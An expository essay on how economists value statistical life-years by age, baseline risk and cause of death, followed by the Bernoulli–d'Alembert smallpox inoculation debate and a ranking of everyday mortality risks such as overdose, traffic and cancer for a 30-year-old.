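The value of a statistical life-year is the corresponding amount for each expected year of life gained. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide the value of a statistical life by remaining life expectancy. For a 40-year-old expected to live another 41 years, $5 million per life is about $122,000 per year.

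Most economists also discount future years, on the grounds that people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. Aldy and Viscusi (2008), in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort*, use the formula

value per year = r × V ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−L)),

where V is the value of a statistical life, L is remaining life expectancy and r is the discount rate. At 3 percent, the 40-year-old's 41 years are equivalent to 23.4 years enjoyed immediately, so each is worth about $214,000.

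The table below starts from $5 million at age 40 and shows what the two assumptions imply at other ages, using the US life table for 2024.

| | Age 30 | Age 40 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life expectancy (years) | 50.3 | 41.0 | 9.4 |
| The same, discounted at 3 percent | 25.8 | 23.4 | 8.1 |
| Value of a life at $122,000 per year | $6.1 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Value of a life at $214,000 per discounted year | $5.5 million | $5.0 million | $1.7 million |
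| Value per year (undiscounted) if every life is worth $5 million | $99,000 | $122,000 | $532,000 |

If every year of life has the same value, saving a 30-year-old is worth 5.4 times as much as saving an 80-year-old. Discounting future years lowers the ratio to 3.2, and a discount rate of 7 percent lowers it to about 2, because most of the younger person's extra years are far in the future. If every life has the same value instead, each remaining year is worth over five times as much for the 80-year-old as for the 30-year-old. The value per year and the value per life can both be constant only if everyone has the same number of years left.

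Even if each year of life has the same value, old people can gain more than young people from some safety measures. A 1 percent cut in the mortality rate for one year removes about 11 micromorts at age 30 and 409 at age 80. With a constant value per year and no discounting, that cut is worth $68 to the younger person and about $470 to the older one, compared with $56 and about $2,000 under a constant value per life.

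Discounting has a large effect on Murphy and Topel's results. They estimate that a 30-year-old American man in 2000 would have needed about $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter, or about $88,000 per year lost. In the same model, a year of life at age 50 is worth over $350,000. The lost years are worth less because they come decades later, and because the model assumes that declining health makes a year in old age less valuable.

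A year of life can be worth several times a person's income, because people also value their free time and value what they buy at more than they pay for it. The figure depends heavily on assumptions. For a 50-year-old man earning $60,000, Murphy and Topel's results range from $169,000 to $731,000 per year, and they used $373,000 in their calculations.

### Russian roulette and the dead-anyway effect

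So far the price of a micromort has not depended on how much other danger a person is in. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed a puzzle about this. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Would you pay more to go from four bullets to three or from one to none? Both changes lower the probability of death by the same amount, one in six, but people see the second as more valuable because it makes them safe.

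Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational person playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove a single bullet. With three bullets left, the player still has a one-half chance of dying, and money is usually worth less to someone who is dead. They call this the dead-anyway effect.

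A simple case shows how it works. Assume that money has no value after death and that the value of being alive is proportional to wealth, w. A player with probability of death p then starts with an expected value of (1 − p) × w. Paying m to cut the probability by r changes this to (1 − p + r) × (w − m). The most the player should pay is the amount that makes the two equal, so

m ÷ w = r ÷ (1 − p + r).

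With one bullet, the player should pay up to one-sixth of their wealth to remove it. With four bullets, removing one is worth a third of their wealth. With six, removing one is worth all their wealth, six times as much as removing the only bullet, because the money is useless unless they survive.

The difference is smaller if people care about what they leave to their heirs. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's main example, the utility of wealth w is ln w for someone who dies and 10 + 5 ln w for someone who lives, so an extra dollar is worth five times as much to someone who lives. A person with 50 units of wealth would pay 57 percent of that wealth to remove one bullet when the gun holds one, 76 percent when it holds four and 92 percent when it holds six.

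The effect disappears if money is worth as much after death as before, and reverses if money is worth more after death. It could be worth more to a parent whose family depends on their earnings, though life insurance would reduce the difference. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, object that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation depends on the absence of markets for life insurance and annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. Pratt and Zeckhauser had already proved that if people could insure fairly against every outcome, including the discovery that they are at high risk, the total they would pay for a given reduction in deaths would not depend on how the risk was distributed.

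Running out of money has the opposite effect. Someone who faces a large risk alone grows poorer with each payment, so each further dollar is harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. With the same utility function, one person facing certain death would pay 42 units to cut the risk by a tenth, while 100 people facing a 1 percent risk each would pay a total of about 26 for the same proportional cut. Either cut prevents a tenth of a death on average. But for a cut of a quarter, the 100 people would pay a total of 64 units, and the one person could pay only 48.

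Pratt and Zeckhauser don't think governments should let the dead-anyway effect guide public spending. Dying patients spend freely because their money will probably soon be of little use to them, but public money comes from everybody. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before knowing their own risks. If everyone had the same wealth, they would want each public dollar to buy the same reduction in risk whoever received it, which saves the most lives. The argument assumes that all the lives saved are equally long.

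### Baseline risk at ordinary death rates

For a small cut in risk, the value of a statistical life has a simple form:

V = (U(alive) − U(dead)) ÷ ((1 − p) × U′(alive) + p × U′(dead)).

The numerator is the gain in utility from being alive instead of dead. The denominator is the expected value of an extra dollar, which falls as p rises if money is worth less after death. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, this fall multiplies V by 5 ÷ (5 − 4p), so V rises by two-thirds when p is one-half but hardly changes when p is 1 in 1,000.

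*Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that a background risk of death lowers the value of a statistical life, under reasonable assumptions about people's attitudes to money and bequests.

The two results are compatible because they measure the reduction in risk differently. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of dying of an illness, and a safer car cuts an independent risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Half the time, the illness would have killed the patient anyway, so the car improves the chance of survival by only 1 in 20,000. The patient gains less from the car than a healthy person would, but money is also worth less to them because they may not live to spend it. The two effects cancel exactly if money has no value after death. If it has some value, the smaller gain in survival outweighs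 the lower value of money, and the patient pays less for the car than a healthy person would.

The table below applies Pratt and Zeckhauser's utility function to both cases. The first two rows use one-year US death rates for 2025.

| Risk of death | Change in value per unit of total risk removed | Change in value per unit of a separate, small risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 percent (age 30) | +0.1 percent | −0.02 percent |
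| 4.1 percent (age 80) | +3 percent | −1 percent |
| 50 percent | +67 percent | −17 percent |

For healthy people, both effects are therefore tiny. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt likewise concluded that large background risks can matter a lot but small ones have negligible effects, and that ignoring background risks is unlikely to cause much bias in most applications. A low baseline death rate mainly affects the value of a risk reduction by giving people more years to lose. Remaining life expectancy falls by a factor of more than five between ages 30 and 80, which is far larger than a change of 1 or 3 percent.

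Serious illness appears to change how much people value added years of life. Lakdawalla and Reif (2023), in *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, built a model of spending and health over the life cycle and applied it to data on adults with various illnesses. They found that sick adults were willing to pay over twice as much as healthy adults for each quality-adjusted life-year (a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year) gained through a lower risk of death. This could explain why people invest less in prevention than in treatment, even when prevention adds the same amount of healthy life.

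Chronic illness does not necessarily reduce what people will pay to live longer. Murphy and Topel quote a 2000 review in which science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency found no published study showing that people with physical limitations or chronic illnesses would pay less for longevity than others.

### Progress against several causes

People can only die once, so removing one cause of death raises the years gained from removing another, as the section on life tables showed. Removing one cause can therefore also raise the amount people will pay to avoid the others.

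*Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues against judging programmes such as measles vaccination or malaria prevention only by deaths from the disease they target. A child protected from measles has more to gain from avoiding malaria, so a measles programme can encourage families to take other precautions. An evaluation that counts only measles deaths may therefore substantially underestimate the benefit. A related working paper, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues), adds that people have little reason to spend money avoiding causes of death other than the most immediate threat.

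Such spillovers depend on how people respond. In a theoretical paper that builds on this work, Chang set out conditions under which investments against different causes of death reinforce one another. If those conditions don't hold, some of these investments can become substitutes, so that people who spend more on one kind of protection want less of another.

Murphy and Topel estimated how much past progress has added to the value of future progress. To value a medical advance, their model multiplies the extra chance of being alive at each future age by the discounted value of a year, then adds up the results. The extra chance is proportional to the existing chance of being alive at that age. Suppose half of a group would reach 80, and a cancer treatment would raise that share by a tenth, to 55 percent. If progress against heart disease had already raised the starting share to 60 percent,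 the same treatment would add 6 percentage points instead of 5.

They estimated how much a permanent 10 percent cut in US mortality from various causes would be worth to people alive in 2000 and to future generations. They then calculated how much of this value was due to the fall in mortality between 1970 and 2000.

| Cause of death | Value of a 10 percent cut (billions of 2004 dollars) | Share due to falling mortality, 1970–2000 |
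|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 5,725 | 22% |
| Cancer | 4,675 | 18% |
| Accidents | 1,398 | 10% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 674 | 23% |
| Infectious diseases, including AIDS | 649 | 9% |
| Suicide | 513 | 10% |
| Homicide | 415 | 7% |
| All causes, including those not listed | 18,536 | 18% |

The fall in mortality thus accounts for $3.3 trillion of the total. Without it, a 10 percent cut would have been worth about $15.3 trillion, so earlier progress raised the value by about 21 percent. The value rose partly because people who expect to live longer are willing to pay more, and partly because more people are alive to benefit. The share due to earlier progress is largest for diseases of old age, since many more people now live long enough to get them, and small for homicide, which often kills the young.

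A cut in deaths from a disease is also worth most to people a little younger than the age at which it usually strikes. A 20-year-old may eventually gain as many years as a 50-year-old from a cure for heart disease, but has to wait longer for them.

These sums do not subtract the cost of finding or providing treatments. Murphy and Topel estimate that growth in US health spending offset 36 percent of the value of the longevity gained between 1970 and 2000. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the years they gained, though the calculation did not include improvements in their quality of life.

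### Wages and age

Murphy and Topel derived the value of life at each age from a model, which they adjusted so that this value averaged $6.3 million between ages 25 and 55. The value peaks at about $7 million near age 30 and falls to $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70. It falls 71 percent between 30 and 70, close to the 68 percent fall in remaining life expectancy in the 2024 life table. But the figures for older people come from the model's assumptions about health, consumption and interest rates, so they are not independent evidence that people value years.

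Aldy and Viscusi looked for direct evidence in wages. They took US survey data from 1993 to 2000 on full-time workers aged 18 to 62 and matched it to the rate of fatal injuries in each worker's industry and age group. They then estimated how much more people earned in riskier jobs after accounting for education, occupation, region, nonfatal injuries and other factors. In 2000, among workers aged 35 to 44, each extra death per 100,000 workers a year was associated with 0.36 percent higher pay. That was about $97 a year after tax, which gives a value of $9.7 million per statistical life.

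The value for the same year was $3.7 million at ages 18 to 24, $9.4 million at 25 to 34, $8.1 million at 45 to 54 and $3.4 million at 55 to 62. The values for the three groups between 25 and 54 did not differ significantly from one another, but each was significantly higher than those for the youngest and oldest groups.

Comparing workers of different ages in a single year mixes the effect of age with that of being born earlier. Older workers belonged to generations with lower lifetime incomes, which would reduce what they paid for safety at any age. Aldy and Viscusi therefore estimated a separate value for each age in each of the eight years. They then followed each generation over time, for example by linking 40-year-olds in 1993 to 41-year-olds in 1994.

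| | Comparing ages in the same years | Adjusted for year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life at 18 | $4.9 million | $3.4 million |
| Peak value | $8.3 million, at 39 | $7.8 million, at 46 |
| Value at 62 | $1.7 million | $5.1 million |
| Peak value per year of life | $375,000, at 45 | $401,000, at 54 |
| Value per year of life in the early sixties | about $150,000 | about $350,000 |

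Aldy and Viscusi rejected both a constant value per life and a constant value per year. Between ages 18 and 46, the adjusted value of a life more than doubles, while remaining life expectancy falls by about 40 percent. One likely reason is that young people have low incomes and can't easily borrow against future earnings to buy safety. A low value for a 20-year-old may therefore reflect a lack of money more than indifference to losing 60 years of life.

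After the peak, the pattern is closer to a constant value per year. Between ages 46 and 62, the adjusted value falls by 35 percent, while remaining life expectancy in the 2024 table falls by about 38 percent. Discounted at 3 percent, the years left fall by only about a quarter, so the value of each discounted year declines somewhat. The unadjusted value falls by 80 percent between ages 39 and 62, far more than remaining life expectancy does.

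The birth-year adjustment thus triples the estimate at age 62, and the underlying data are also noisy. For workers aged 45 to 54, the estimated value of a life was $1.8 million in 1993, $5.4 million in 1997 and $8.1 million in 2000. Earlier wage studies had produced negative values for workers above some age between 42 and 60, which would mean that these workers were accepting lower wages for more dangerous work. Most of these studies assumed that the value changed linearly with age and that everyone in an industry faced the same risk. Fatal accident rates rise with age in nearly every industry, so using the industry average misstates older workers' risk.

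Even accurate wage data stop at about the age after which most deaths occur. Krupnick (2001), in *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, noted that existing estimates tended to come from adults in the prime of life, whereas most people who benefit from environmental programmes are older or may have chronic heart and lung disease. *A Tale of the Tails* (2024) examines the same gap at both ends of the age range. It criticizes discounts for older people as arbitrary and notes that a premium for children based on their longer life expectancy would conflict with how the value changes with age in wage data.

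### Surveys of people's own risks

Surveys can include people who have retired. Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues (2001), in *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, asked people in Hamilton, Canada, and across the United States what they would pay to reduce their own risk of death. The answers implied values between $930,000 and $4.8 million per statistical life, in 2000 US dollars. People would pay more for larger reductions, which suggests that they took the numbers into account, but the amounts varied little with age.

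Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 survey studies and found them split on whether older people would pay less than younger people for a small reduction in their risk of death. Among the studies that did find a decline with age, the size of the decline varied widely.

Studies of how age affects the value of protection need to distinguish a person's current age from their age when the risk would strike. *Two types of age effects in the demand for reductions in mortality* used a national survey about preventive health care to separate the two. It found some support for the theory that people value protection more when the risk comes later in life. But as people grow older, the value they expect to place on protection at any given future age falls. A study that records only current age combines these effects, and its result may depend on whether its questions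 concern an immediate or a distant risk.

The evidence on people's own risks does not show that value falls throughout life in proportion to years left. If it did, a life would be worth about 61 percent less at 70 than at 40. The wage data adjusted for birth year show a roughly proportional decline over part of middle age, but they end at age 62, and surveys of older people often find a much smaller decline or none. One possible reason is that older people have fewer other uses for their money, so they will pay more for each year they have left.

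### Choosing whom to save

Asking people what they would pay for their own safety reveals little about whom they think a public programme should save. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans by telephone to choose between two medical programmes with the same cost. In a national sample of about 1,000 households, some respondents chose between saving 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds and saving a larger or smaller number from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. Others compared programmes for 40-year-olds and 60-year-olds, and some people in a separate Washington survey compared programmes for 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds. A second question then changed the numbers to make the rejected programme more attractive.

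Given a choice between saving 200 people aged 20 and 600 people aged 60, 86 percent of respondents chose the 20-year-olds. That share fell to 56 percent when the older group numbered 1,000 and to 40 percent when it numbered 6,000. For the median respondent, saving one 20-year-old was equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds.

Most respondents cared about age, but they gave young people far more weight than they would have by counting years of life lost. The table below compares the median answers with the ratio of remaining life expectancies in the 2024 US life table.

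| Age of the younger person | Number of 60-year-olds judged equivalent | Ratio of years left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 7 | 1.7 |

Discounting would widen the gap, because at 3 percent a 20-year-old has only about 1.7 times as many discounted years left as a 60-year-old. Cropper and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers and found that the most preferred age was 28. They suggest people may give extra weight to saving those raising young children.

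The preference for the young did not depend on the respondent's age, so it was not mere self-interest. A 60-year-old may therefore be willing to pay as much as a 40-year-old for their own safety and still think that a public programme should save the 40-year-old first.

Cropper and colleagues did not tell respondents how long people of each age could expect to live, so the answers are not a strict test of whether people count years. They doubt that this omission explains the result, since few people would think that a 20-year-old has seven times as many years left as a 60-year-old. Some respondents may also have ignored the numbers. Forty percent preferred saving 200 people aged 40 to saving 6,000 aged 60, even though saving the older group would save about 16 times as many years of life.

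In the same surveys, the median respondent thought that saving one person today was as good as saving 2.3 people in five years, which implies a discount rate of nearly 17 percent a year. Over 100 years, the implied rate was 3.4 percent a year. These answers support some discounting, but they don't give a single rate to use in the conversion formula. They concern other people's lives at different dates, whereas the formula discounts later years of one person's life. Many respondents who always chose to save people now also said that technological progress would provide ways to save people later, so they may not have accepted that the future programme would save the stated number.

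### Is avoiding cancer worth more?

The comparisons so far have treated all deaths at the same age as equally bad. But a person might pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid dying in a car crash, because people dread cancer and it often involves a long illness.

Most estimates of the value of life can't settle whether people value lives saved or years gained. In the OECD's newer data, 38 percent of estimates concern sudden causes of death, such as traffic accidents, and only 14 percent concern long-term illnesses, such as cancer. The rest are mixed or unclear. Wage studies mainly measure the extra pay workers accept for a higher risk of fatal accidents.

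The delay between exposure and death further complicates the comparison. Someone exposed to a carcinogen at 40 might die of cancer at 60, losing about 24 years of life instead of the 41 lost in a fatal crash at 40. If each year of life had the same value and future years were discounted at 3 percent, preventing the cancer death would be worth less than 40 percent as much as preventing the crash death. People would pay the same to prevent either death only if they considered death from cancer at least two and a half times as bad for reasons other than the lost years and the delay.

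*Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, a British study with funding from the workplace safety regulator, tried to separate these effects. Participants traded a risk of dying from cancer against a risk of dying in a road accident, rather than against money. Both the kind of death and the delay before it significantly affected their choices. Illness before death accounted for most of the premium for avoiding cancer.

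People therefore seem to pay extra to avoid cancer for reasons other than lost years, but most of the premium is for avoiding the illness. The premium should be larger for cancers that make people ill for longer, and a long delay before death can cancel it out. An analysis that already counts the illness as lost quality-adjusted life-years would double-count much of the suffering if it also added the full premium.

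## Personal decisions: smallpox inoculation, everyday risks and tests of wording

In April 1760 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris heard a paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli about accepting a small, immediate risk of death in exchange for a longer life. Smallpox was killing about one person in 13. Inoculation meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with material from a smallpox sore. It usually caused a mild illness followed by immunity, but it killed a few people. Bernoulli calculated that inoculating every newborn would add about three years to the average life. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert replied that nobody can just subtract a risk of dying this month from a gain of years in the distant future. People who use life expectancy to decide about driving or statins today face the same disagreement.

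### Bernoulli's model

*An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints the paper in English with a modern commentary. Bernoulli started from a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley compiled for the city of Breslau. It gave the number of people alive at each age, but not how many of them had already had smallpox. To estimate that number, Bernoulli assumed that each year the disease infects one in eight of the people who have never had it. He also assumed that it kills one in eight of those it infects, whatever their age, and leaves the rest immune for life.

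Let ξ be the number of people alive at age x, and s the number of them who have never had smallpox. Infection removes an eighth of s each year. Deaths from other causes reduce s and ξ by the same proportion, so they cancel out of the ratio between the two. Solving the equation gives

s ÷ ξ = 8 ÷ (7e^(x/8) + 1).

The share of people who have never had smallpox falls from 100 percent at birth to 57 percent at age 5 and 9 percent at age 20. Each year, one in 64 of those who have never had it (an eighth of an eighth) dies of it. Bernoulli removed these deaths and recalculated the survivors at each age, which produced an early cause-eliminated life table. He then asked what would happen if inoculation at birth prevented all smallpox but killed some newborns.

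| Survivors of 1,300 births | With smallpox | Without smallpox | Inoculation kills 1 in 200 | Inoculation kills 1 in 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after inoculation | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,293.5 | 1,162 |
| Age 1 | 1,000 | 1,017 | 1,012 | 909 |
| Age 2 | 855 | 882 | 877 | 788 |
| Age 15 | 628 | 705 | 701 | 630 |
| Age 25 | 565 | 644 | 641 | 576 |
| Average life | 26 years 7 months | 29 years 9 months | 29 years 7 months | 26 years 7 months |

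Bernoulli thought a risk of 1 in 200 was the worst case. At that risk, inoculation shortens the average life by less than two months, which leaves a gain of three years. To cancel the gain, inoculation would have to kill 10.6 percent of newborns (last column). That is more than the 7.7 percent whom smallpox killed, because most of its victims had already survived infancy and so had more years ahead of them than a newborn. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, calculate that a five-year-old in Halley's table had 14.5 more years left than a newborn. In Bernoulli's figures, each smallpox death took away about 41 years of life.

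### D'Alembert's objections

In his best-known argument, from *On the Duration of Life*, D'Alembert (1768) imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live another 100 years. The average player gets 50 years, more than most people of the time could expect, yet he thought nobody would enter. The lottery concentrates the risk of dying in a moment, whereas in ordinary life it is spread over decades. He complained that everyone who had calculated the value of life had ignored this difference.

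D'Alembert applied this to inoculation. Suppose a person can expect to live another *a* years, and inoculation would add *c* years but has a 1/*n* chance of killing them. The expected loss is *a*/*n* years, and by ordinary arithmetic inoculation is worthwhile if *c* is larger. But the person runs the risk within a month, while the *c* years begin only after the *a* years end. He concluded that the loss should count for more than *a*/*n* and the gain for less than *c*, especially if the extra years come after 60 and bring infirmity. He admitted that he could only guess how much more or less.

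Economists would now call these adjustments discounting, risk aversion and a correction for quality of life. D'Alembert held the same view about money. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), he denied that a 1 in 2 chance of 1,000 écus is equivalent to a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million écus, although both are worth 500 écus on average.

The lottery shows that average length of life is not enough to decide between two prospects, but it is a poor analogy for inoculation. As Gosztonyi (2021) points out in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, d'Alembert seems to have overlooked that Bernoulli's three years are an average. Inoculation gives about one child in 13 an average of 41 more years, often starting in early childhood, rather than adding three years to the end of everyone's life.

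In Bernoulli's table, smallpox kills 17 of 1,300 newborns in their first year. Inoculating them all at a 1 in 200 risk of death would kill 6.5 at once, but after about five months more of them would be alive than without inoculation, and this remains true at every later age. Except in those first months, inoculation therefore makes an early death less likely, unlike D'Alembert's lottery, which makes it more likely. A parent who especially dreads an early death has a stronger reason to inoculate.

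The choice could be different for adults. If Bernoulli's assumptions held at every age, anyone who had never had smallpox would run a 1 in 64 risk of dying of it each year, so waiting four months would be as dangerous as inoculation. But if the true risk for a 30-year-old were only 1 in 1,000 a year, waiting would take five years to become as dangerous. Someone with young children might reasonably prefer to wait, to have a lower risk of dying during those five years.

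The objection about time therefore depends on another of d'Alembert's criticisms, that Bernoulli had no data on how the risk varied with age. D'Alembert was right about this. Dietz and Heesterbeek found that smallpox was least deadly at around age 15 in Verona, and that the rate of infection peaked at around age 7 in The Hague. In 1796 the mathematician Trembley still blamed the lack of exact observations for the length of the dispute.

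D'Alembert also proposed a better way to remove a disease from a life table. His method uses only the disease's mortality rate at each age, which is the number of deaths from the disease divided by the number of people alive. Adding up this rate over all ages before a given age and raising e to the sum gives the factor by which survival to that age would increase. Unlike Bernoulli's formula, this works for cancer or heart disease as well as for infections that leave people immune. Both methods assume that the people saved face the same risks from other causes as everyone else.

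### The individual and the State

If inoculation killed 1 in 9.4, average life would be the same as with smallpox, but there would be fewer survivors at every age until 15 and more afterwards. Bernoulli argued that this would still be a gain, because all the extra deaths would be of children "useless to the State". He asked whether a country would rather have 1,000 children who all die at 20, or 500 who die in the cradle and 500 who live to 40, and chose the second. D'Alembert offered individuals a very similar choice and expected them to choose the first. Both men therefore rejected average life as the measure, but they disagreed about which option was better when the averages were equal.

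D'Alembert also noted that the average is only one way to describe the length of life. The age by which half of a generation has died is just as natural a measure. In Bernoulli's tables, eliminating smallpox raises this age from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months, a gain of nearly 13 years, but raises the average by only 3 years 2 months.

Inoculation also raised the question of responsibility. A father who has his son inoculated may cause the boy's death within weeks, whereas a father who refuses leaves the matter to nature. Gosztonyi explains that many people saw a moral difference between the two, and d'Alembert doubted that statistics would console the first father. By Bernoulli's figures, a newborn is about 15 times as likely to die of smallpox as of an inoculation that kills 1 in 200, but that comparison can't settle how much blame a father deserves if inoculation kills his son.

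D'Alembert was not against inoculation. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), he wanted better statistics, and compensation or memorial medals for the families of people it killed. *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024) notes that few people rejected Bernoulli's model because of d'Alembert's criticism, though the mathematicians Condorcet and Laplace thought the criticism had merit.

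Neither man's calculation for an individual accounts for what other people do. Dietz and Heesterbeek estimate that smallpox would die out once about 80 percent of people were immune. If everyone else had accepted inoculation, a family that refused would have avoided both the disease and the 1 in 200 risk from inoculation. The best choice for one person can therefore conflict with the best choice for everyone, even if the only goal is longer life.

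### Four risks at age 30

Multiplying the probability of death by the years at stake is also a way to rank modern dangers. In the table below, the overdose rate is Garnett and Miniño's figure for 2024. The other rates are round numbers typical of US death records in the early 2020s, so the order of suicide and traffic is uncertain. The third column multiplies each rate by the 50.3 years that an average 30-year-old has left.

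| Cause of death | Deaths per 100,000 a year, ages 25–34 | Life expectancy lost to the coming year's risk (days) | Life expectancy lost to the risk over the rest of life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 30.4 | 5.6 | about 180 |
| Suicide | about 18 | 3.3 | about 90 |
| Traffic | about 16 | 2.9 | about 80 |
| Cancer | about 8 | 1.5 | about 780 |

Cancer is the smallest of the four risks over the coming year but by far the largest over a lifetime, because its death rate rises steeply with age. At some point in people's forties, it begins to kill more of them than overdoses do.

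The last column requires a separate estimate for each cause. The overdose estimate combines the 2024 death rate at each age with the share of 30-year-olds who will live to that age and the years they will have left. The suicide and traffic estimates are based on the assumption that the rate stays the same for life, so each annual death per 100,000 shortens a 30-year-old's expected life by about five days in total. The cancer estimate multiplies the National Safety Council's lifetime odds of 1 in 7 by the National Cancer Institute's estimate of 15 years lost per death.

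The Council's lifetime odds for suicide (1 in 88) and motor vehicle crashes (1 in 101) correspond to average rates of about 14 and 13 per 100,000 across all ages. Using these rates would lower the two lifetime losses to about 70 and 60 days without changing the order. A few overdose deaths are suicides, so the table counts them twice.

D'Alembert's objection is stronger for cancer than it was for smallpox, because most of the loss from cancer is decades away. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year reduces the lifetime loss to about 190 days for cancer and 70 for overdose, which lowers the ratio between them from more than four to one to about three to one. Better treatments may lower it further before today's 30-year-olds grow old.

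Both columns assign the loss to the year of death instead of the year of the dangerous behavior, so neither is a complete guide to action. For a habit whose harm accumulates, the useful number is the eventual loss caused by another year of it. Spiegelhalter estimates that people who smoke 15 to 24 cigarettes a day lose 10 microlives, or five hours, each day, which adds up to 76 days for each year of smoking. That is more than 13 times the average loss from the coming year's overdose risk. A 30-year-old smoker who looked only at the 1.5 days for cancer might wrongly conclude that quitting can wait.

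### Adjusting the ranking to one person

Few people face the average risk from all four causes. Someone who never takes opioids or illegal drugs can avoid nearly all of the 5.6 days lost to overdose, which leaves suicide and traffic at the top of their one-year ranking. A 30-year-old with opioid use disorder, however, loses about 150 days a year.

Driving risk depends on distance, speed, alcohol and the time of day. A person who drives half the average distance has roughly half the average risk as a driver, but driving less does not halve their risk as a pedestrian. Suicide risk also varies widely, and is much higher than average for people with severe depression or a previous attempt. Guns account for 56 percent of the suicides in the National Safety Council's figures, so keeping guns out of reach during a crisis may matter more than any precaution on the road.

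For cancer, too, the loss depends on the period considered. If a family history doubles someone's cancer mortality at every age, a 30-year-old loses only another day and a half of life expectancy from the risk in the coming year, but roughly two years from the risk over a lifetime. That person has little reason to fear dying of cancer soon but a strong reason to ask about screening.

These adjustments should multiply the rate for the person's own age group, and they should not count the same effect twice. A sober daytime driver, for instance, can't apply the full reduction for being sober and then the full reduction for driving by day, because drunk drivers cause many of the crashes at night.

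### Choosing what to change

A large risk is worth acting on only if something can reduce it without too much sacrifice. The expected gain from an action is the probability of death, times the share of that risk the action removes, times the years of life at stake. The person can then weigh this gain against the money, time and pleasure they would give up and the action's other effects on their health.

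In *How to avoid dying in a car crash*, a forum post from 2012 or earlier, a young American man found that traffic crashes were the most likely cause of death for men aged 15 to 24, and he listed ways to drive more safely. According to the statistics he collected, about half of fatal crashes happened at night, and the death rate per mile was about three times as high at night as by day.

If these figures still hold, about a quarter of driving takes place at night, and a driver who moved all their night driving to the daytime would cut their risk by about a third. This would add about a day of life expectancy per year for the average 30-year-old in the table. The true gain is probably smaller, because some of the danger of night driving comes from tiredness and alcohol rather than darkness. Someone who would have to give up an evening job or most of their social life might sensibly keep driving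 at night.

Speeding is easier to judge because its main benefit, like its harm, can be measured in time. The post cites an Australian finding that, where the limit is 60 kilometres an hour, the risk of a crash causing injury or death doubles with each 5 kilometres an hour above it. Suppose a 30-year-old drives for an hour a day at the limit and runs the average traffic risk, which shortens life expectancy by 12 minutes a day. Driving at 65 would save less than 5 minutes a day. If it doubled the risk of death, it would shorten life expectancy by another 12 minutes. It would also endanger other people.

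Other precautions in the post are hardly worth the trouble. The young man planned to avoid driving on the first snowy day of the season, when fatal crashes were 14 percent more likely than on later snowy days. In a reply, another reader calculated that men of his age faced a traffic risk of about 0.9 micromorts a day, so an extra 14 percent was about 0.13 micromorts. For a person with 57 years left, this is about four minutes of life expectancy. At the reader's price of $10 per micromort, avoiding it was worth little more than a dollar. Even if snow made every trip ten times as dangerous, the extra 14 percent would reduce life expectancy by about 40 minutes.

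The same reader criticized the focus on driving. Young men rarely die of heart disease, but many more of them will eventually die of it than of crashes, so changing their diet or exercise might gain more years than changing how they drive. A cyclist in the discussion pointed out that avoiding crashes can conflict with getting exercise. Cycling to work may be more dangerous than driving, but it provides exercise without taking extra time, and he estimated that exercising separately would take him 400 hours a year.

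In Spiegelhalter's figures for men, the first 20 minutes of moderate exercise a day is associated with a gain of about 70 minutes of life expectancy, and the next 40 minutes with a gain of only about 20. A man who dislikes exercise and cares only about his total free time would therefore do best to stop after the first 20 minutes. The extra 40 minutes may still be worthwhile if he enjoys it or if it keeps him healthier, because microlives don't measure quality of life.

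In *What's More Dangerous, Your Aspirin or Your Car?* (2007), Joshua Cohen and Peter Neumann give another reason not to judge activities by risk alone. They estimated that daily aspirin kills about 10 of every 100,000 users a year, roughly the same as the death rate from travelling by car. The comparison puts the danger of a drug in perspective, but it can't show whether anyone should take aspirin or drive, because it leaves out benefits such as preventing heart attacks and providing transport.

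At 50, an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death shortens life expectancy by about 28 hours. To outweigh that risk, daily aspirin has to add more than 28 hours a year by preventing heart attacks and other illness. Whether it does depends on the patient, since someone who has already had a heart attack has far more to gain than a healthy person. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that people aged 60 or over not start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke.

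### Tests of wording

Bernoulli expected the number of lives saved to interest more people than the increase in average life, though both describe the same benefit. He explained that the first assigns the whole benefit to those who are saved, whereas with the second "we distribute the same benefit over the whole generation".

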